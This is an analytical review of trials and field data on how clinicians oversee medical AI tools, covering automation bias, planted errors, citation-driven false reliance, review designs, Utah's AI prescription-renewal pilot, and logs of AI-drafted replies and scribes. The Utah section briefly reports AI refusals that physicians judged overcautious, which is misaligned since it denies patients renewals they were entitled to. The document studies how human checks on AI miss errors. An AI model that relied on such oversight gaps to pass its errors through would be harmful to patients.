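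The physicians, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional medical resources, but did not have to. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

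Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis could therefore earn some points for recording the evidence against it.

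| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages probably understate the effect of the faulty advice, because they appear to cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group would have scored only about 62% on the other three. Its scores also varied more, which is consistent with physicians doing well on some cases and badly on others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors may have had a larger effect on those who read them.

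The trial shows that a 20-hour course, probably longer than most clinicians get, did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points instead of 14, in which case the course would have prevented more than half of the harm. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with the faulty recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

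Still, a hospital that relies mainly on training should expect many errors to get through. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that AI-trained physicians did better when the display also included cues about how reliable each recommendation was.

The physicians in this trial would arguably also have met the EU AI Act's training requirement for human overseers.

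### Wrong suggestions during a consultation

Written cases give the physician all the information at once. In a real consultation, the physician has to decide what to ask, and an early suggestion from an AI system can influence both the questions and the conclusion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask.

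Thirteen family physicians from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose 40 difficult cases and randomized whether the physician saw an AI assistant's suggestions in each consultation. The assistant worked only from the dialogue, not the case descriptions. After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses.

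With the assistant, physicians included the correct diagnosis in an estimated 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations with it took about 11% longer. The physicians could not look anything up in either condition, so the gain over ordinary practice, where a doctor can open a guideline or ask a colleague, might be smaller. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

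This trial studied errors the assistant actually made instead of planted ones. The assistant, which also used GPT-4o, gave wrong leading suggestions in 98 of the 260 consultations. It generated suggestions even when physicians could not see them, so the researchers could measure how often a physician would have made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion.

| | Physician saw the suggestions | Physician did not see them |
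|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| First diagnosis matched a correct suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The right-hand column shows that physicians reached the same wrong answer in 40% of comparable consultations without seeing the AI's suggestion, so the 57% overstates how often the suggestion misled them. The cases were hard, and some symptoms probably misled both physician and model. Some of the other experiments have no group working without AI, so they may overstate its influence in the same way.

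Seeing a suggestion raised the match rate by about 17 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong and 18 when it was correct. The physicians seem to have moved towards the assistant's answer about equally in both cases, with little sign that they could tell good suggestions from bad. Accuracy still rose overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong. The counts are small, however, and after adjustment the effect of a wrong suggestion could be anywhere from a 3-point decrease to a 37-point increase, so the trial does not establish that the assistant caused overreliance.

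The assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of consultations. In the easiest quarter, physicians did about 8 points worse with it than without it. A physician who already knows the answer has little to gain from a list of alternatives and may switch to a wrong one. But the researchers defined easy cases as those that unassisted physicians had solved, which favours the unassisted group in this comparison. They treat the finding as something to investigate further.

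### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Clinicians might catch more errors if they could see the basis for the AI's advice, which is the idea behind the fourth criterion of the FDA's exemption for decision support.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong AI predictions, in a trial published in *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and predictions from an AI model. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When that model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy was still about 9 points below the starting level, too small an improvement to show that the explanations helped. Cusacovich and colleagues cite the trial among evidence that explanations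 alone do not reliably prevent overreliance.

A language model can offer a passage from a guideline or textbook, which is easier to check than a highlighted X-ray. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches dermatology sources before it answers and cites the passages it used. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, most of whom had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, for a total of 736 decisions.

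The physician first answered each question alone. CORA's answer then appeared with the passages it cited, and the physician rated whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, the physician could keep or change their original answer. The invitation did not reveal that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. These totals do not measure how well physicians told good advice from bad, because CORA was usually right and a physician who just copied it would also have improved. Chanda and colleagues therefore looked separately at two situations in which the physician's response to CORA could change the outcome.

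*Relative AI reliance* is how often the physician switched to CORA's answer when the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the physician kept their own answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

The physicians scored 64.3% on the first and 64.6% on the second, so they were not copying blindly. But both scores depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA.

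| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong and its citations looked irrelevant, the physicians almost always kept their correct answers. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they abandoned their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it does not establish the answer.

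The lower row contains only 48 decisions. The plausible range is 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure. The gap is too wide to dismiss as chance, but its size is uncertain.

It is also uncertain whether the citations caused the reversals. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the citations independently of whether they believed the answer, but could not ensure that they did. A stronger test would randomly attach supporting, irrelevant or no citations to the same answers.

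Chanda and colleagues reason that no source could truly support an incorrect answer, but they took the correct answers from existing exam collections. A current guideline can contradict the answer to an old exam question, and a physician who followed the guideline would then count as misled. This could explain a few of the 15 reversals, though probably not most.

Using citations as a guide was reasonable on average. Among questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought the citations supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when most did not. A doctor who learns from experience that well-supported answers are usually correct will be least suspicious of the few well-supported answers that are wrong. This is a serious problem for the FDA's fourth criterion, because a developer could display the basis for every recommendation, and physicians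 who read it might still accept some wrong recommendations because of it.

Physicians also lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases when CORA was right, and gave up a correct answer in 17 cases when CORA was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, about 5 points more than the physicians achieved with its help. Supporters of AI without routine human review could fairly cite this result, at least for exam questions on which the system has found relevant sources. The study used only such questions, which made up less than half of the original collection.

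The physicians answered before they saw CORA's answer, so the counts also show how much their errors and CORA's overlapped. The physicians were initially wrong in 215 decisions and CORA in 92, and both were wrong in 44. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27. The overlap is about 1.6 times that, well above the limit of 1.2 that Amoei and colleagues suggest for hospitals' own audits. But CORA was right in 171 of the 215 decisions that the physicians initially got wrong, so it could still have been a useful second check.

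### How far the results apply to practice

In all these experiments, the AI output was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a product that drafts notes or messages.

| Study | Share of AI output that was wrong | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions (30%), after ten correct ones | Planted |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts (22%) | Planted |
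| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases (50%) in one group | Planted |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 98 of 260 consultations (38%) | The assistant's own |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 decisions (12.5%) | CORA's own |

Experiments with high AI error rates produce more total harm than would occur in practice. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did very badly when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but a working system would be wrong much less often. Readers can be vulnerable to an AI system's errors and still do better with it overall. In a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people.

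The experiments may overstate how likely doctors are to catch any single error in practice, though, because participants who encounter a mistake in every fourth or fifth draft have more reason to keep looking than a doctor who rarely sees one. This is an inference from older research on automation, since none of the five studies compared a high error rate with a low one.

Experience with a tool could also make clinicians better at noticing its errors. Over several months, a doctor may learn that the tool has no access to outside prescriptions and start to check for them. Clinicians can't learn this in an experiment with only 18 messages or six cases. But such learning helps only with errors that recur and that somebody eventually notices.

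The absence of real patients also has an uncertain effect. A physician may take less care over a fictitious child with ketoacidosis because no child can be harmed, but volunteers who know that researchers will study their answers may concentrate harder than they would at the end of a clinic. In practice, doctors can open the full record or phone the patient, whom they may remember from an earlier visit, but they also face interruptions and have other messages to answer.

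Another limitation is that these studies used older models. Qazi and colleagues used GPT-4o, as did Cusacovich and colleagues, and CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Developers have since released much stronger models, which would make fewer of the mistakes in these studies. This matters less where researchers planted the errors, as Qazi and colleagues did, because a planted error is just as wrong whichever model it is attributed to. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes that newer models still make.

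The results apply most directly to advice and replies to patients. None of these experiments asked doctors to check a scribe's note against their own memory of a consultation. A chart summary is probably closer to the tested tasks, since its reader often has no such memory.

In the earlier example, ten of a health system's 10,000 replies a month lack a vital warning, which allows a rough estimate for patient messages. If the system's doctors caught a third of the faulty replies, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did, six or seven would still reach patients every month. If the rarity of faulty replies halved that detection rate, eight or nine would. To test the effect of rarity in a simulation, researchers would need about 80,000 drafts to obtain as many readings of faulty ones as Biro and colleagues did. Reading them at half a minute each would take nearly 670 hours. Hospitals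 whose doctors already read that many drafts at work could test the effect more easily.

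## Trials of different ways to organise the human check

If doctors miss most of the errors in the AI drafts they review, a hospital can try organising the review differently. In trials, researchers have varied how the AI presents its answer, whether it presents one at all, and whether the doctor sees it before or after forming an opinion. Several trials also scored the AI working alone, and it usually did at least as well as the doctors it was helping. Nearly all the trials concern diagnosis or treatment, so they are a less direct guide to reviewing notes and summaries.

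### Explaining the answer

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three versions of GPT-4's advice, and did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

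| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's first answer was correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists followed a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, each briefly justified | 65% | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

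Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 5 to 19 points.

The ranked list did worst, although doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Radiologists in this trial were far more likely to accept a wrong answer when it headed a list than when it stood alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so the reader stops searching for a sixth. The result runs counter to the FDA's 2022 view that a single recommendation carries more risk of automation bias than a list.

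The researchers credit the step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 for the bare diagnosis and 13 for the top diagnosis in its ranked list. The benefit to radiologists remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Bokov and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations containing errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. Hospitals therefore have better grounds for avoiding ranked lists than for expecting written reasoning to help radiologists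 spot mistakes.

### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

A developer can also program an AI system to withhold output that is likely to mislead. Simulations of this approach usually assume that clinicians who see no prediction will decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

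Each clinician treated nine fictional patients, based on real ones, who had acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and each condition needed its own treatment. The clinicians worked without AI on the first three cases. On the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the researchers withheld some predictions and showed a message that the model "defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

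| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be the more dangerous error. The clinicians had all confirmed that the AI might still have detected signs of a condition when it deferred, but some may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Or the predictions they could see may have drawn their attention away from the conditions they had to judge without one.

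Among clinicians who had used decision support before, the rate of missed treatment was only 2 points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among the others. Practice may therefore help, although the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and deliberately hid some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. A working system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong and would still show some wrong ones, so it would probably help less. Developers of drafting tools face a similar risk. If a tool leaves out advice because its confidence is low, the doctor may not supply that advice, even when the tool flags the omission.

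### Whether the AI or the doctor goes first

Seeing the AI's answer first may pull a doctor's own judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared showing the AI's answer first with showing it second, using 70 US physicians who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Of these, 27 saw an analysis from a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as medical reference sites, then received the AI's opinion and a table comparing it with theirs, and could revise their answers.

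Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, as the trial was designed to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of 1 to 16. This runs against the concern that seeing the AI's answer first would anchor physicians to it and worsen their decisions, at least with a model as accurate as this one.

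Having the doctor assess a case before seeing the AI's opinion also leaves a record of what the doctor thought unaided, so a hospital can measure whether the AI helps. In this trial, the AI's second opinion raised physicians' scores on diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. This order might also help doctors in court, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's alert.

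However, the AI was less independent when it went second, as the trial's figures above show, even though it was instructed to ignore the doctor's answer. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hiding the analysis until the doctor has committed to an answer. The trial did not test this arrangement.

### An AI interview with a doctor's approval

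A more radical design gives the conversation with the patient to the AI and has a doctor approve the result. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested this design in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), using a Google system called g-AMIE. The system asks the patient about symptoms and medical history by text chat until it has enough information to suggest diagnoses and a plan. It must not give the patient individual medical advice, meaning any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to them. A separate AI agent checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it.

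The system then writes a structured note and a draft message to the patient. An overseeing primary care doctor reads both alongside the full transcript at a convenient time. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation, where they can resolve any doubts about the draft by questioning the patient directly. The patient receives no advice until the doctor has decided.

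Patient actors played out 60 scenarios with g-AMIE and with two comparison groups, one of primary care doctors with less than five years of independent practice and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups worked under g-AMIE's rules, so they took a history without giving advice and passed a note and draft message to an overseeing doctor. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE higher than both groups on its questioning, case summaries, and proposed diagnoses and plans. The final decisions, after the overseeing doctor's review, were also better with g-AMIE.

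The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, as the researchers acknowledge, because few of them normally interview patients without giving any advice. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the doctors on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to this kind of interview. Overseeing g-AMIE took doctors less time than a full consultation, but the consultation times came from earlier research. The trial therefore shows that g-AMIE did better than clinicians who worked in the same way, but not how it would compare with an ordinary appointment.

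Good final decisions are also weak evidence that the overseeing doctors caught mistakes, since a doctor who approved a sound draft without reading it would score well too. One of g-AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. The overseeing doctor, who had never met the patient, had to notice the omission to correct it.

### Good advice that doctors left out

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at what doctors do with good advice. They recruited 101 US physicians in general fields such as family and internal medicine, and each wrote management plans for six cases from the NOHARM benchmark. In this crossover study, every physician wrote two plans with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any resource they chose, including AI, for a total of 606 plans.

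The physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Some did not use the AI at all, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case. In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians with AI help still scored below many AI systems working alone.

The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had simply added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. The reason lies in how the score works. It rewards a plan for including appropriate actions and penalises it for inappropriate ones, with more weight on errors that could cause severe harm. Without the weights, the formula is:

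score = 2 × appropriate actions in the plan ÷ (all actions in the plan + all appropriate actions for the case)

Suppose a case has ten appropriate actions. The physician lists five of them. The AI lists seven, including four of the physician's five, and adds one inappropriate action.

| Plan | Appropriate actions | Inappropriate actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| AI | 7 | 1 | 0.78 |
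| Both combined | 8 | 1 | 0.84 |

The combined plan includes the AI's mistake, but the three actions that the physician had missed outweigh it. The combined plan is also better than the AI's plan because the physician contributed one action of their own.

This way of scoring favours long plans. It counts medical harm but not cost, and patients may follow a plan with 20 items less well than one with five. The automated grader is also strict about implied actions, which could penalise physicians who write briefly. But the physicians received nearly the same instructions about completeness as the AI systems, so writing style is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

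### Two readings of the same results

In other trials, too, AI alone scored higher than clinicians who used it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians listed the correct diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly but not significantly above the physicians it assisted. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

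One reading is that hospitals should use less human review because it can remove correct content. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, found in a trial of 227 radiologists that AI assistance did not help them on average because they gave its output too little weight. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This would stop doctors from overruling good advice in the first group of cases, but nobody would be there to catch the AI's confident mistakes.

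The evidence for this interpretation comes mostly from doctors who wrote their own answers and consulted an AI. Removing a suggestion from a finished draft takes more effort than ignoring it in a chat window. Doctors who review drafts may therefore keep more of the AI's advice, good and bad, than the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study did.

The other reading is that test cases leave out much of what clinicians contribute. Everett and colleagues note that their cases supplied the history, examination findings and test results that a doctor normally has to collect. Wu and colleagues added details to some cases to make the questions answerable. A written case about clarithromycin would probably list the patient's simvastatin, but a real drafting tool may work from an incomplete medication list. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* compares such studies to licensing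 exams, which isolate one kind of reasoning, and calls for trials in live clinics.

This objection is sound, but clinicians may not make up the difference in practice. A doctor who knows the patient well may not use that knowledge in half a minute of reading. Google's study also weakens the objection, because g-AMIE took the history itself and still did well, although its patients were actors.

Doctors seem most useful when they know something the AI does not, and least useful when they choose among its suggestions with the same information. A hospital could therefore have the software prompt the doctor for facts missing from the record before the AI writes a plan. Afterwards, the software could list any recommendations the doctor left out and prompt for a decision on each. This would address the problem Wu and colleagues found, but doctors might start to dismiss a long list without reading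 it.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in human review with real patients. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It asks patients about their health and other medicines, checks for drug interactions and passes doubtful cases to a clinician. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The law does not normally let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

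The pilot has three phases. In the first, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Accounts differ on the size of this phase and on what follows. Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients, followed by 1,000 patients whose renewals physicians review only afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a 10% sample in the second phase.

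Fierce Healthcare reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the launch. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians thought 31% of the AI's refusals on clinical grounds were too cautious.

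These figures imply about 720 recommended renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would have questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 would have satisfied neither physician. Some of those 22 may have been harmless, but without review they would all have gone to the pharmacy. If physicians later check a random 10%, they will see about two of the 22, and the patients may already have the drugs by then.

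The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient renewing her simvastatin forgot to mention a new course of clarithromycin, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), Utah's AI office evaluated whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, which would be a partial remedy. The state has also begun an independent review of the results.

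About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. State officials kept the pilot running and set up a working group with the board.

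*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's pilots also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The published Doctronic results still come only from the phase in which a physician approved every renewal. They cannot show how many harmful renewals would reach patients if physicians checked only a sample, or whether those physicians would find the harmful renewals in the sample.

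## Records of oversight in everyday care

Hospitals can study oversight without running an experiment, because their records software already logs much of what clinicians do with AI-generated text. The logs cover far more messages and notes than any experiment could. But unlike researchers who plant errors in drafts, hospitals usually do not know which drafts are wrong.

### What a log can measure

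In an inbox with AI drafting, the clinician sees the patient's message and the draft, then clicks "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". The software stores that choice, the time of each click and the text of the reply. Analysts can use these records to work out how often clinicians use drafts, how long they spend reading and writing, and how much of each draft they keep.

They often measure the last of these by counting words. A common score, ROUGE-1, gives the share of the draft's words that reappear in the reply. It is a poor guide to safety. If a doctor adds "stop your simvastatin" to a 50-word draft, the reply still contains every word of the draft, so the score is 100%, the same as if she had sent it unchanged. If she rewrites half the draft in a warmer tone but leaves out that instruction, the score drops to about 50%.

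When a doctor sends an AI draft unedited, she may have checked it against the patient's record and found nothing to change, or she may not have read it. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 50-word draft takes about 12 seconds to read, and a doctor who sent it after four seconds can't have read it properly. But if the draft stayed open for three minutes, she may have been checking it carefully or talking on the phone. To find out how many unedited drafts needed editing, a hospital would need someone else to check a sample against the patients' records.

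### Draft replies in working inboxes

US health systems published the first results from AI tools that draft replies in 2024. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found 23 studies, only seven of them in live records systems. Average use in those seven pilots was no higher than 20%. At UC San Diego Health, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* linked access to drafts with longer reading times and longer replies, but found no change in the time physicians spent replying. Another pilot with 162 clinicians also found no time saving, although the clinicians reported less exhaustion.

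One pilot in the review recorded that staff used 17.5% of the drafts and sent 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures refer to all the drafts, staff sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost unchanged. By September 2025 there were 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still describes low use, a near-universal need for edits and inconsistent time savings.

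In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4 drafted replies from the patient's message and parts of the record, including the medication list. The clinicians sent 919 replies and started 58% of them from the draft, but in more than half of those cases they kept less than 10% of its text, by the researchers' measure.

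| Median time in seconds | Blank reply (390) | Draft, at least 10% kept (227) | Draft, less than 10% kept (302) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting to write | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| Writing or editing | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 157 | 153 | 171 |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft wrote faster but spent 19 seconds longer before they started, so they saved almost no time overall. Those 19 seconds would be enough to read a typical 53-word draft, with about six seconds left to look anything up. The comparison is rough because clinicians chose which messages to answer from a draft, and those who started with a blank reply may have read the draft too.

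The 10% cut-off is also imprecise. Replies below it had a median ROUGE-1 score of 0.58, versus 0.16 for blank replies, so clinicians probably used more of some of these drafts than the label suggests. Some clinicians may have opened a draft by mistake and deleted it.

Use varied by specialty, from 21% of replies in oncology to 95% in neurology and 100% in orthopaedics. All the specialties used the same instructions for the model, which may have suited some kinds of question better than others.

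The hospital had told the model to give no medical advice, which helped to keep the tool outside the EU's device rules. A draft that followed this instruction could not tell a patient to stop her simvastatin, even if the drug was on the medication list given to the model, so the physician would have to add the warning. In the one exchange that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues print, the physician did add medical advice. The draft advised a patient with norovirus to wait until the three weeks of possible infection had passed before sending a stool sample. The physician changed this to four weeks after the virus and explained what would happen if the result was high.

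Physicians often rewrote the drafts, which is reassuring, but nobody checked the 919 replies for errors. The researchers still conclude that their results imply safe use.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used logs from 75 staff at a large New York health system to study when AI-drafted replies to patients save time. Staff used 19.4% of drafts, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. Turnaround was 6.76%, or about 20 seconds, shorter with a draft. But the model wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. If the 19.4% covers only messages that got a reply, 1,000 incoming messages would produce 1,000 drafts and 200 replies, about 39 of which began with a draft.

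TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the researchers could not tell from the logs how many of the other 961 drafts staff read, but they estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* suggests drafting replies only to messages where a draft is likely to help. This could improve safety as well as speed, since staff who see fewer useless drafts may read the rest more carefully, though the study did not test that.

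*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) examines the same problem by looking at how much editing drafts would need. According to Patient Care, the Dartmouth-led analysis drew on more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff and found that drafts may not consistently reduce clinicians' work and could add to it. Sarah Preum, one of its senior researchers, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Such drafts are difficult to review because their style does not reveal the faults that remain.

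### AI scribes in use

The strongest evidence on AI scribes concerns time. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA Health to one of two scribes or to neither. Physicians given Nabla spent about 9.5% less time on each note relative to those without a scribe, while those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot had no clear saving. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, which may have diluted the effect. The logs recorded all time spent in the note, without separating correction of the AI's text from other work.

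The physicians also reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, often omissions. These reports include only the errors they noticed. Fox and colleagues and the Ontario auditors often found errors in notes of simulated visits, but their checkers could compare each note with the whole conversation, which a doctor signing a note from memory cannot do.

The time a doctor spends in the note also leaves out work that falls to other people, which a hospital would have to count to know whether a scribe saves time. Preston and colleagues suggest that a scribe could turn a tentative discussion into a definite plan. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that they might halve a tablet if the dizziness continues, and the note says that the dose has been halved. The doctor saves a minute, but a fortnight later a pharmacist spends ten minutes trying to work out why the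 prescription doesn't match the note. The pharmacist wasn't in the room, so they may reach the wrong answer.

### When the recording is gone

The recording of the visit is the only complete evidence of what a note should contain. At Sharp HealthCare, the vendor deleted recordings after about 30 days. Once a recording is gone, a reviewer can still compare the draft with the signed note to see what the doctor changed, but can't see what the AI scribe left out and the doctor forgot to add.

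If a patient mentioned chest pain when climbing stairs and neither the draft nor the signed note includes it, the record still looks complete. A transcript helps reveal such omissions but doesn't fully replace the audio recording. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the transcript and the note will contain the same error, so comparing them won't reveal it.

There are good reasons to delete recordings, since they contain the most private things patients say. Preston and colleagues also note that some patients may be less willing to discuss matters such as substance abuse while a scribe is listening. A hospital could still have someone check a random sample of notes against the recordings before the deletion deadline, or ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings longer. If it does neither, it loses its best chance to measure how often notes from its own clinics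 leave things out.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed field evidence on how clinicians respond to AI advice comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask. In 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its records software. The first version gave advice from GPT-4o when a clinician clicked a button.

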